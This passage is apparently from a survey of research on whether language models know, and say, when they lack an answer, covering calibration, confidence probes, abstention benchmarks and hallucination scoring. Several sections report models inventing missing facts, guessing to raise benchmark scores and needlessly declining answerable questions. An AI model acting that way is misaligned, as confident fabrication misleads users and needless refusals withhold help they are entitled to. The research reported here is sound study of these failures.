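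For a new adult, the total weight including that patient is 10, and the threshold must cover 80% of it, or 8. The scores up to 0.60 cover only 6.5, so the threshold rises to 0.90. For a new child, the total weight is 12.5 and the threshold must cover 10. That is more than the combined weight of all nine cases, so the set has to include both diagnoses. If there were no children at the old hospital, there would be no weights to calculate. The developer also has to know the weights or estimate them from unlabelled new inputs, and errors in the weights weaken the guarantee.

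Saeed and colleagues also cite an adaptive version by Gibbs and Candès, which makes no assumption about how the data change. After each case, it updates the working value of α:

α(next) = α(now) + γ × (α(target) − miss),

where miss is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. Twelve misses in a row would take α from 0.1 to below zero, at which point the sets include every category and can't miss. Since α can't drift far outside the range from 0 to 1, hits and misses must balance out. After *T* cases, the miss rate is within 91/*T* of the target, or less than one percentage point after 10,000 cases.

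This works in both of the hospital's worlds because the method receives the right answer after every case. A hospital might get those answers weeks later, if at all. The guarantee also applies only to the average over time, so it allows a run of misses just after the scanner changes. A useless system could satisfy it by listing every possible diagnosis in nine cases out of ten and none in the tenth.

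### What a certificate of abstention rests on

Saeed and colleagues built SHIFT-JEV to give small language models what their paper's title calls "certified abstention" under distribution shift. The system uses half of its labelled data to learn a score for the risk of error and to propose thresholds. It then tests the thresholds on the other half, from strictest to most permissive. A threshold passes if, with 90% confidence, the error rate among the answered cases is below the target. Testing stops at the first failure, and the system uses the last threshold that passed.

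The proof requires new cases to be exchangeable with the labelled ones from the same regime, the paper's term for a known source of data. The paper states, "No such guarantee is possible for unseen shifts", so the certificate covers only shifts that the developer has already sampled and labelled. For unseen shifts, the only available check was to count how often the error rate exceeded the target.

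Sample size limits what can be certified even within a known regime. To certify an error rate of 5%, a threshold needs at least 45 answered cases without an error, because 0.95⁴⁵ is just under 0.1. With the 60 to 350 answered cases available, the observed error rate had to be below about 2% to 3%. This is largely why the full system declined almost everything at the 5% target. In one run, the strictest threshold failed, which ended the testing, although more permissive ones would have passed.

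SHIFT-JEV also monitors the stream of inputs and switches to a stricter threshold after an alarm. Some shifts could not be detected by checking inputs individually. When only the mix of news topics changed, monitors based on confidence or distance from familiar data detected at most 1% of the shifts. A test that compared the frequencies of the model's predicted labels with their usual frequencies detected 95% for the smaller model and 99% for the larger, after about 36 cases.

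Detecting a shift and switching thresholds didn't restore the guarantee. On exam questions, switching cut the share of simulated streams with too many errors from 98% to 44% for the smaller model, but only from 100% to 84% for the larger. On requests that often matched none of the options offered, switching raised the smaller model's share from 20% to 38%.

With labelled data from a new regime, the developer can retrain the model and certify a new threshold. Saeed and colleagues used 300 cases per regime for retraining and another 160 to certify the threshold. On the requests with missing options, the larger model had declined every case under the old threshold. After retraining, it could answer 67% of them with a 3.5% error rate. On financial news, the retrained model answered only 7.3% of cases and was wrong on 27% of those, well above the 10% target.

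## Whether language models can tell what they do not know

Most of the methods that coped with new inputs needed labelled examples of them, or at least needed to see some in advance. People ask language models about every subject, so nobody can collect examples of everything. A model would be safer to use if something in it indicated which questions it could answer, including on subjects that nobody had tested. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, looked for such a signal in models with up to 52 billion weights.

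### Two probabilities from 2022

The first, P(True), is the probability a model gives that a particular answer is right. The model answers a question. The researchers then show it the question and its answer, and ask whether the answer is (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to "(A)" as the next piece of text.

Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was usually close to 50% and poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples improved its calibration. Showing the model five of its own attempts at the question also helped, though less for maths and code than for short answers. Models of every size found it harder to judge answers from large models than from small ones. A model also tends to find its own answers plausible, which makes it harder for the model to recognise its mistakes.

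The second, P(IK), for "I know", is the probability that the model will answer a question correctly, estimated before it answers. Kadavath and colleagues had a model answer each trivia question 30 times. If it was right 20 times, for example, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" to the training data and 10 labelled "I don't know". They gave the model an extra output and trained it to predict the label from the question alone.

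A high success rate doesn't always mean that a model knows the answer. Asked to "Name a composite integer from 1 to 100", a model that picks numbers from that range at random will be right about three times in four.

To find out whether P(IK) worked on new kinds of question, the researchers trained one version on trivia alone and another on trivia, arithmetic, story completion and programming. These are the results for the largest model:

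| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | Brier score, trivia only | AUROC, four kinds | Brier score, four kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.151 | 0.873 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.194 | 0.987 | 0.042 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.431 | 0.853 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.164 | 0.881 | 0.109 |
| Maths word problems | 0.624 | 0.200 | 0.752 | 0.121 |

On arithmetic, the trivia version ranked questions even better than on trivia, but its probabilities were far off, as the Brier scores show. On story completion, it gave low probabilities to nearly everything. Its Brier score of 0.431 was much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always reporting 50%.

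The word problems are the fairest test of transfer, because neither version was trained on them. Training on more kinds of question improved the ranking, but it also shifted P(IK) from mostly too low to too high.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the model had learned to predict it from bare questions alone. For a question about which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, P(IK) rose from 18% to 78% when the prompt included a Wikipedia article containing the answer. For word problems, P(IK) was lower with misleading hints than with good ones, but the misleading hints still partly fooled the model.

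### Three sources of confidence

P(True) is a token probability. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model gives a probability to every token that could come next. Reading these probabilities takes no extra training, but they measure how likely the text is, not directly whether it is true. If a model gives 45% to "Washington" and 45% to "George Washington", it may look unsure even though both answers name the same person.

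Written reasoning can make token probabilities a poor measure of a model's confidence. Once a model has written "therefore the answer should be C", the token "C" is almost certain to come next, however weak the reasoning was. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* when they compared token probabilities with the confidence that models state in words.

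Anyone can get a model's stated confidence by asking for a percentage, and that figure can take all of the model's reasoning into account. But the percentage is generated text, and the model may have learned it from how people write about confidence. On one test, 91% of the figures from ordinary chat models were multiples of five, compared with fewer than 1% of token probabilities. In the three models where Michael and colleagues could compare them, stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated than token probabilities.

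The third source is the model's activations, the numbers that its layers pass on as it processes text. Researchers record these on questions where they know whether the model was right, then train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations whether the model is right. P(IK) is similar, but its training changed the whole network. A probe can find information that never reaches the output. It requires access to the network and labelled questions, and like a temperature, it may fail on questions unlike those used to fit it. It also can't show that the model uses the information. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and see whether the output changes.

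### How a familiar name can lead to invention

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, asked two of Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2 billion and 9 billion weights, for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They left out all other names.

They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into a few patterns from a large collection. One pattern was active for LeBron James, the film *12 Angry Men* and the song "Yellow Submarine". Another was active for a made-up player, Wilson Brown, and the made-up titles "20 Angry Men" and "Turquoise Submarine".

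Next, the researchers added these patterns to the activations of the smaller model's chat version as it responded to 100 questions about unknown names. Adding the "unknown" pattern made it decline almost every question. When they removed that pattern from the network's weights, the model declined far fewer questions than usual. Adding the "known" pattern reduced refusals only slightly, but in one example it made the model invent an answer about Wilson Brown. The "unknown" pattern seems to work partly by making later parts of the network attend less to the name, from which they would normally extract facts.

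Ferrando and colleagues found similar but weaker effects in the larger Gemma model and in Llama 3.1 8B. In their interventions, the added pattern was about twice as large as the activations it modified, so the patterns may have less influence at their normal strength.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

1. When a user asks a question, a "can't answer" pattern is active by default and pushes the model towards declining.
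2. A name the model knows well, such as Michael Jordan, activates "known" patterns that suppress the default, and the model answers.
3. An unfamiliar name, such as Michael Batkin, doesn't suppress it, and the model declines.
4. If the name is familiar but the requested fact is missing, the "known" patterns may suppress the default anyway. The model then produces something plausible.

The researchers saw the last step when they asked Claude for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher. Claude named a famous paper on image recognition that Karpathy had not written. The "known" patterns were active, though more weakly than for Michael Jordan, and Claude declined to answer when the researchers suppressed them strongly enough. The researchers also deliberately made Claude invent an answer. When they switched on the "known answer" patterns, it claimed that Michael Batkin plays chess.

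The evidence from Claude comes from a handful of short prompts, chosen from cases where the method gave clear results. Some interventions failed. For example, activating the "unknown name" patterns was not enough to make Claude decline the question about Michael Jordan. The experiments establish that this mechanism can produce invented answers in one model from 2024, but not how many it causes or whether today's much stronger models work the same way.

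Still, familiarity with a name gives a model a rough estimate of how well it knows a subject, which MYCIN lacked. The estimate is too coarse to prevent every fabrication, because a model may know a subject well enough to rule out some false claims about it but still not know a particular detail.

Ferrando and colleagues also looked for a signal that a particular answer would be wrong. In an older Gemma model with 2 billion weights, the best single pattern separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.732 on questions the model had not declined. The same pattern was active in news reports where the cause of a fire was still under investigation, so it may represent missing information in general rather than the model's own lack of it. The researchers caution that recognising names may be specific to recalling facts and doesn't imply other kinds of self-knowledge.

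### Problems that have no answer

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, tested five open reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. They gave the models 284 maths problems that were unsolvable because, for example, a number was missing or an operation was undefined. They told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked information, but the models did so only 17% to 54% of the time.

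In some failures, the model silently made up the missing information, such as a $9.99 handling charge, and gave a definite answer. The three models with the most detailed figures did this on 17% to 28% of the problems. In about two thirds of their failures, these models instead repeated the same reasoning until they reached a limit of 10,000 tokens without giving an answer.

To look for an internal signal, Liu and colleagues collected activations while the models worked on 2,000 pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems. They trained a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of the activations, to tell the two kinds apart. On new problems, they averaged the probe's predictions over all the reasoning so far. The probe's accuracy rose as the reasoning went on, and by the end it was above 80% for most of the models.

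The researchers also interrupted failed attempts and asked for an immediate answer. In more than half of the circular attempts, this could produce a correct "I don't know". When told that the problem was unanswerable, the models could also often explain what was wrong with it.

The word "knowingly" in the paper's title overstates these results. An accuracy of 80% still means one mistake in five. The models' written working may also have mentioned the missing information, in which case the probe could have picked up something that any reader would notice. But the models failed to act on information that was available during their reasoning, and Liu and colleagues showed that software could use it. Whenever the probe's estimate passed a threshold, their program warned the model that the problem might lack information and told it to stop if so.

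| Model | Unsolvable problems declined, before | After | Solvable problems right, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 16.9% | 60.9% | 62.0% | 60.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 21.1% | 73.9% | 69.7% | 67.3% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 37.0% | 74.3% | 70.4% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.2% | 75.3% | 60.9% | 61.6% |
| Qwen3-14B | 54.2% | 78.2% | 66.6% | 65.0% |

The large gain came with little loss on solvable problems. Activations were also a better trigger for the warning than the model's own interim answers. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B declined 74% of the unsolvable problems when the probe triggered the warning, but only 42% when an interim "I don't know" triggered it.

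### Stated confidence on hard and easy questions

Michael and colleagues tested the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They preregistered the study, committing to their main analyses in advance. On six sets of questions, the models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time.

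That nine-point gap depends on how many of the questions were hard. The table compares five of the models on logic puzzles from a law school entrance exam and reading questions from a college entrance exam.

| Model | Logic: right | Logic: confidence | Reading: right | Reading: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 36% | 86% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 38% | 90% | 92% | 86% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 45% | 71% | 99% | 83% |
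| o3 | 97% | 82% | 98% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 98% | 99% | 93% |

GPT-4o was more confident on the puzzles it mostly got wrong than on the reading questions it nearly always got right. The puzzles were easy for o3, which was underconfident on both sets. A test with only reading questions would have suggested that language models are underconfident.

Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built LifeEval, a test that varies only difficulty. A model is told, for example, that an American man has lived to at least 25. It guesses his age at death and estimates the probability that the guess is within a certain number of years. Official life tables give the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, average confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, the figures were 80.5% and 92.0%. Confidence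 rose by only 46 points while the true probability rose by 82.

Psychologists found the same pattern in people in the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. Noise alone can produce it in both people and models. If confidence is a noisy indication of accuracy, it will change less than accuracy does as difficulty changes, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show whether models are better or worse calibrated than humans.

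Reasoning models did much better on LifeEval than the other models. The correlation between their confidence and the true probability averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the others, and their expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.037, compared with 0.150. Some of the reasoning models may have memorised the life tables. An automated check found strong signs of this in about 71% of the answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, but almost none in those from Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Sonnet 4. The two Claude models still had lower ECEs, at 0.040 and 0.063, than any chat model.

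Reasoning may well make models' stated confidence more accurate, but the study compared different models, not the same model with and without reasoning. Reasoning models also weren't reliable on every test. In one, the researchers showed each model a set of answers, told it that the answers were its own and asked how likely each was to be right, without prompting it to reason first. About 52% of the answers were right, while average confidence was 54% for o3 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.

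### Self-knowledge, familiarity or difficulty

A signal can predict a model's errors without containing any information about that model. Even without knowing anything about a language model, most people would guess that it is more likely to correctly name the capital of France than Bolivia's finance minister in 1953. P(IK) might likewise measure only how hard a question is. A signal should count as self-knowledge only if it provides information about the model's chance of answering correctly that an equally capable outsider couldn't work out from the question.

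Ordinary tests are poor at detecting the difference. Suppose two models answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 700, both are wrong on 200, and exactly one is right on each of the other 100. Someone who knew only the second model's results could correctly predict the first model's in 900 cases, so only the 100 questions on which they differ are informative.

Kadavath and colleagues tried this with two models, A and B, that had the same design and size but different training text. The table gives each model's average P(IK) on the trivia questions that only one of them got right.

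| | Only A was right (650 questions) | Only B was right (826 questions) |
|---|---|---|
| **A's P(IK)** | 0.463 | 0.408 |
| **B's P(IK)** | 0.409 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was higher on the questions it could answer itself, which general difficulty can't explain, but the differences were only about six points. In a second experiment, the researchers trained each model to predict both models' records. B predicted its own record better than A predicted B's, with an AUROC of 0.872 against 0.846, but both predicted A's equally well.

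*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) argues against self-knowledge in language models. It trained Qwen2.5-72B and Llama3-70B to predict their own and each other's success on exam questions. Qwen predicted Llama's success better than Llama did, which suggests that general ability matters more than any private information a model has about itself. Llama could still have had a small advantage from such information, which Qwen outweighed by judging difficulty better. The two models may also have agreed on most of the questions.

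Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) addressed both problems in *Masked by Consensus*. They trained probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, using either its own activations on the question or another model's. The model's own activations gave no advantage on standard tests, but when the models disagreed, its own activations consistently gave better predictions for factual knowledge, though not for mathematical reasoning. The factual advantage developed from the early and middle layers onwards, which fits the retrieval of stored facts. Ferrando and colleagues had also found their clearest "known" and "unknown" patterns in the middle layers.

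This is the best evidence that some signals are specific to one model. It rules out general difficulty as the full explanation for factual questions. Familiarity could still explain the results, because models trained on different text will be familiar with different names. Familiarity is a limited form of self-knowledge, since it depends on what the model has stored about a subject but doesn't show whether that includes the requested fact. For maths, the results favour general difficulty as the explanation. A signal that a problem is unsolvable, like the one Liu and colleagues found, may also be information about the problem rather than the model.

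Researchers could distinguish familiarity with a person's name from knowledge of a particular fact by asking a model many questions about the same person. If a signal reflects only familiarity with the name, it should be about equally strong for the facts the model knows and those it doesn't. Researchers could also teach a model one new fact about an obscure person and check whether its confidence rises only on questions about that fact.

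Another approach is to compare different attempts at the same question, so that neither difficulty nor familiarity with the subject can explain a difference between them. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) did this with a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly, and found that the activations still carried a signal about which of two answers was right.

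Across different questions, the evidence from that model was weaker. When it had written 48 tokens without stating an answer, a probe on its activations predicted success with an AUROC of 0.758. Simple features of the text gave 0.515, and a classifier that used the words of the question and the partial answer gave 0.641. But a language model trained to read the same text did about as well as the probe. The sample included only 45 wrong answers, so the size of the probe's advantage over the simpler methods is uncertain.

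A signal doesn't always have to be private to a model to help prevent silent failures. If Qwen can predict Llama's mistakes, a developer can use Qwen to check Llama. But a check based only on general difficulty will miss mistakes peculiar to one model, such as errors about a common fact that its training left out. The model's own activations could help most in those cases.

Models may also have privileged information about their behaviour without being able to tell whether they are right. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's explanation of its answer helped to predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a model of another family that had given the same answer, even when that model was stronger. Similarly, a person who always misspells "accommodate" the same way can predict how they will write it next time and still believe that the spelling is correct.

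## Whether language models say that they do not know

A language model's activations can indicate that it lacks an answer even when it gives one. Users see only the reply, so researchers also test whether models decline to answer when they should. The results depend a good deal on why the model should decline.

### Four reasons to decline

| Reason | Example | A suitable reply |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the fact | The birthday of a little-known scientist | Admit not knowing |
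| The question lacks information | How much of a drug to give a dog, when the dose is per kilogram and the user hasn't given the dog's weight | Ask for the weight |
| The question has a false premise | The year of Einstein's second Nobel Prize | Point out that he won only one |
| The question has no settled answer | Whether there is life on other planets | Explain that nobody knows |

Only the first reason depends on the model. A model with more knowledge may be able to give the birthday, but no amount of knowledge would let it give the weight of somebody's dog. Researchers can therefore label a question with a false premise once and use it to test every model, but "I don't know" may be the right reply to the birthday question from one model and a needless refusal from another.

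### AbstentionBench

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues at Meta, 2025) is the broadest test of the other three reasons. The team reviewed 82 existing datasets and kept 17 that included questions a model should decline. They made three more from maths and science exams by deleting the background to each question and leaving only its last sentence. The benchmark has more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison. The unanswerable questions may lack context, be unclear about what the user wants, rest on false premises, have unknown answers or depend on personal opinion. A sixth group asks about things that may have changed since the model's training, which is the closest the benchmark comes to testing for missing facts.

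A small language model judged whether each reply declined to give a definite answer. Asking for clarification or expressing uncertainty counted as declining. The judge was right on 88% of a sample that people had labelled. The main measure was recall, which is how often the tested model declined when it should have. Kirichenko and colleagues also measured precision, the share of refusals that were appropriate, and found it generally high.

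Researchers tested 20 models from 2024 and early 2025, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Recall ranged from nearly perfect on one set of questions with unknown answers to nearly zero on a set of medical questions. Average recall was about the same for Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion weights, although larger models usually do better on ordinary benchmarks. One possible reason is that increasing a model's size mainly adds knowledge, and most of these questions don't depend on knowledge.

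Kirichenko and colleagues found that training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer questions. Abstention was 24% lower on average in two reasoning models than in the chat models developers had built them from, and it dropped even on maths and science questions, which reasoning training concentrates on. One of the models, s1.1, often made up information that the question left out. When the researchers let it reason for longer, up to about 4,000 tokens, its accuracy on answerable questions rose, but the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained stayed flat or fell. The reasoning often expressed doubt that was missing from the final answer.

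Two pairs of models are a small sample, and the researchers had checked the judge only on replies from GPT-4o and Llama, neither of which is a reasoning model. But a second experiment had a similar result. The developers of Tülu 3, an open model, published copies of it from each stage of training. Recall mostly improved while the model learned from sample replies and from people's preferences, except on questions with missing context. Recall then fell in the last stage, which rewarded answers that a program could verify.

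Kirichenko and colleagues also wrote a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the user's question, that described when a model should decline to answer. It raised recall in both ordinary and reasoning models with no significant loss of precision. They doubt that a prompt can fix a model's reasoning about uncertainty, but the improvement suggests that the models could recognise more of the questions they should decline than they declined by default.

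### Newer reasoning models

These results describe models that are now well over a year old. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, 2026) repeats the comparison with reasoning models from six families, most of them newer, with 4 to 32 billion weights. It uses 500 questions from AbstentionBench and 500 from a set of school maths problems, some with a number removed. Although the prompt warned the models that information might be missing, every reasoning model did worse at declining unanswerable questions than at answering the others. The ordinary chat versions did better at declining.

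The models needed at most about a quarter of their reasoning on unanswerable questions to identify what was missing, but they then kept reasoning. The 83 people in a parallel experiment spotted unanswerable questions more accurately and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. The comparison somewhat favours the people, because they saw examples first and then chose between two labels, while the models had to raise the problem in a written reply.

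Tsvilodub and colleagues then trained four small models with a reward for correct outcomes and a penalty for continuing to reason after the text had established whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average and the reasoning became 44% shorter, with little harm to ordinary answers. The training and test questions differed but came from the same two collections, so the improvement may not carry over to other kinds of questions.

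### Why a guess scores better than a blank

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked a leading open model three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, telling it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong. AI researchers call such plausible falsehoods hallucinations. The paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, is mostly by researchers at OpenAI and explains them in two parts.

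The first part concerns a model that has only learned to imitate text. Birthdays follow no pattern, so the model can't work out one it hasn't read. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This is because the number of facts that appear only once indicates how many others the text left out. The bound assumes that the model is well calibrated as a predictor of text. Hallucination isn't inevitable, since a program could look up the answers to a fixed list of questions and reply "I don't know" to everything else.

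The second part explains why later training doesn't remove the problem. Most benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. If a model's best guess has probability *p* of being right, guessing scores *p* points on average and declining scores 0, so guessing is better however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave it partial credit, but possibly less than it gave an answer containing a hallucination.

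Suppose two models can each reliably answer 60 of 100 questions and have a 25% chance of guessing right on each of the others. The first declines to answer the other 40 and scores 60. The second guesses, gets about 10 of them right and 30 wrong, and scores about 70. A developer who chose by score would pick the second, which gives about 30 wrong answers without warning.

The proposed remedy is to subtract points for errors. Let the penalty be *k*. Answering then earns

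*p* − (1 − *p*)*k*

on average. If a model should answer only when its chance of being right is above *t*, answering must earn exactly 0 at *p* = *t*. Solving *t* − (1 − *t*)*k* = 0 gives

*k* = *t* / (1 − *t*).

With *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The paper's text gives 2 for this threshold, but a penalty of 2 matches a threshold of two thirds.) An answer with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, and one with a 70% chance loses 0.2 points on average. The model that declined 40 questions still scores 60, while the one that guessed scores 70 − 90 = −20. This is Chow's rule with declining treated as a quarter as bad as an error.

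Some school exams have long used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues add that the question should state the threshold, so that a model can adjust to it, and that developers should build the penalty into the main benchmarks instead of creating separate tests for hallucination. Researchers could then vary *t* and see whether a model declines to answer more often as the penalty rises.

As with Chow's rule, a model that overestimates its chance of being right will still answer when it should decline. Penalizing wrong answers in a test only reveals this overconfidence, though the same penalty in training could teach the model to make better estimates.

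The paper also proves less about the cause than its title suggests. It shows that guessing is the best strategy under right-or-wrong scoring, but it does not show how much the wish for high scores shaped any particular model. Developers choose their own training rewards and could penalise errors regardless of how benchmarks are scored. The drop in Tülu 3's recall after training on verifiable answers fits the argument, but it was caused by a training reward rather than a leaderboard.

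The scoring also works badly for some kinds of question. A biography may contain fifty true statements and one false date, and Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that a scheme with only "right", "wrong" and "I don't know" cannot grade it well. They also concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error does, which varies too much between users to build into a test. When a question has a false premise, a response that points this out is correct and should earn the full point rather than the zero given for a blank.

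### Measuring hallucination with AA-Omniscience

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, with 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. Each question has a short, exact answer. The models have no access to search, and their instructions are to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than a wrong answer. Another language model then grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted.

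If *c*, *p*, *i* and *a* are the numbers of replies in those four groups, the test's main score is

100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

An error costs one point, which corresponds to a threshold of 50% in the formula above. The hallucination rate is

*i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*).

The second formula leaves out correct answers, so the rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one. A model that is seldom wrong can still have a high rate.

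In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 ranked first on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with 79% of answers correct and a score of 67. The score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, so about 12% of its answers were wrong, and the remaining 9% were declined or partly right. Its hallucination rate, the share of wrong answers among those that weren't fully correct, is 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. The table compares it with three models from the 2025 test, with missing figures calculated from these formulas.

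| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (2025) | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | 56% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 33% | 49% | 46% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 62% | 26% | 58% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026) | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

Haiku has less than half Fable's hallucination rate but gave nearly twice as many wrong answers. Users have far more reason to trust a definite answer from Fable than one from Haiku. The current version of the test has dropped questions that had become too easy, so the comparison probably understates the improvement since 2025.

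The rate is still informative because it is roughly the share of a model's failures that are silent. Fable fails on 21 questions in 100, and on 12 of those 21 it gives a wrong answer as if it were right. It fails much less often than GPT-5 did, but more than half of its failures are still silent.

Other models now do much better on this measure. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest rates in the December results, both 4%. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that Carbon had the lowest rate among models that got at least 45% of the questions right. If Carbon did reach 45%, it was wrong on at most about 2% of all questions.

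A low rate doesn't require knowledge. In June 2026, the lowest rate that Artificial Analysis listed was 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. A program that declined every question would have a rate of 0% and a main score of 0, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models in the original test. Jackson and colleagues point out this weakness, but add that no model came close to declining every question. The most cautious model attempted 42% of them.

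Carbon must have given up some coverage. Its main score was at most 64, because the three highest scores all belong to versions of Fable and the third is 64. With so few wrong answers, Carbon can have answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, and it must have declined or partly answered at least a third. Which model is better depends on how much harm an error does. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1 for each wrong answer, Fable's score would fall from 67 to about 43, while Carbon's would be somewhere between 38 and 62, depending on its accuracy.

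Some of the incentive that Kalai and colleagues wanted now exists. The machine-learning writer Raschka notes that accuracy on this test counts for 10% of Artificial Analysis' overall index of model ability, and avoiding hallucination counts for 5%. The hypothetical model that declined 40 questions would score 10 × 0.6 + 5 × 1 = 11 points towards the index. The model that guessed would score 10 × 0.7 + 5 × 0 = 7, because it gave a wrong answer to every question it didn't get right, rather than declining.

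### Needless refusals

AA-Omniscience can't show whether a model declined questions it could have answered, since nobody sees the answer it would have given. Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, came closer to showing this with 194 multiple-choice questions from research on the Arctic. Each question had four answers and a fifth option to abstain. One version included the right answer. In the other, the researchers replaced it with a wrong one, so abstaining was the only correct choice. They tested eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google three times on each version. The table covers five of them, and its shares of right and wrong answers are approximate, calculated from the published scores.

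| Model | Declined, right answer present | Right | Wrong | Declined, right answer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63% | 34% | 3% | 74% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41% | 40% | 19% | 48% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36% | 45% | 19% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6% | 56% | 38% | 10% |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 58% | 42% | 2% |

The models that declined more made fewer errors when the right answer was available, but also got fewer questions right. Astra was wrong only 3% of the time but declined nearly two thirds of the questions. Wilcox and colleagues count all of those refusals as false abstentions, because a right answer was available.

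That is too harsh if Astra did not know the answer. Sol answered almost everything and got 58% right, but some of its correct answers were probably lucky guesses. A model that knew 43% of the answers and guessed at random on the rest would get about 57%. By this rough estimate, if Astra knew as much as Sol, it needlessly declined around 9% of the questions, not 63%. Astra may know more, in which case more of its refusals were needless.

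The models did worse on the second version of the test, which removed the right answer. The share of refusals rose by only five percentage points on average, and the increase was statistically significant only for Astra and Fable. Even so, Astra's wrong answers rose from 3% to 26% of the questions, and Fable's from 19% to 53%. The models seem to have chosen the best option available without checking whether it was good enough. A list with no right answer resembles a question with a false premise, and here even the models that declined to answer often declined the wrong questions.

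Language models wrote and checked the questions, and no Arctic expert reviewed any of them, so some of the answers marked correct may be wrong. The test also used only one prompt. Its figures are better evidence of how much current models differ than of how often any of them declines to answer in ordinary use.

### Everyday questions

Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked several leading chatbots the same 22 questions on topics including voter ID and support for asylum seekers every day for ten weeks in 2026. Its staff scored the replies by hand for accuracy, openness about uncertainty and sources, timeliness, consistency and balance.

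Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports that chatbots answered many questions reliably, and that none repeated the main false claims behind the most sensitive questions. But some presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave one answer for the whole United Kingdom when the rules differ between its four nations. In a few cases the answers were inconsistent, and one model stopped giving a coherent answer.

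Two of these failures match categories in AbstentionBench. An outdated figure falls under stale facts, and a question about the rules that doesn't mention where the user lives falls under missing information. Refusing would be a poor response to either, because a chatbot can give the date of its figure or explain that the answer for England doesn't apply in Scotland. A user who gets the English rule without that caveat has no way to notice the problem. Benchmarks that sort replies into answers and refusals can miss the value of such caveats.

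The study used only 22 questions, so it can't establish how often chatbots mislead people. It does show that the problem also occurs with questions that researchers didn't design to be unanswerable. An earlier analysis by Full Fact gives similar examples from news events, such as the chatbot Grok identifying footage of a fire in Glasgow as an incident in Tel Aviv.

### Rewarding calibrated confidence

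If training that rewards only right answers encourages guessing, a different reward might discourage it. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, tested this with a method called RLCR, which works as follows:

1. The model reasons about a question and gives an answer.
2. It writes a short analysis of how uncertain the answer is.
3. It states its confidence, a number *q* between 0 and 1.
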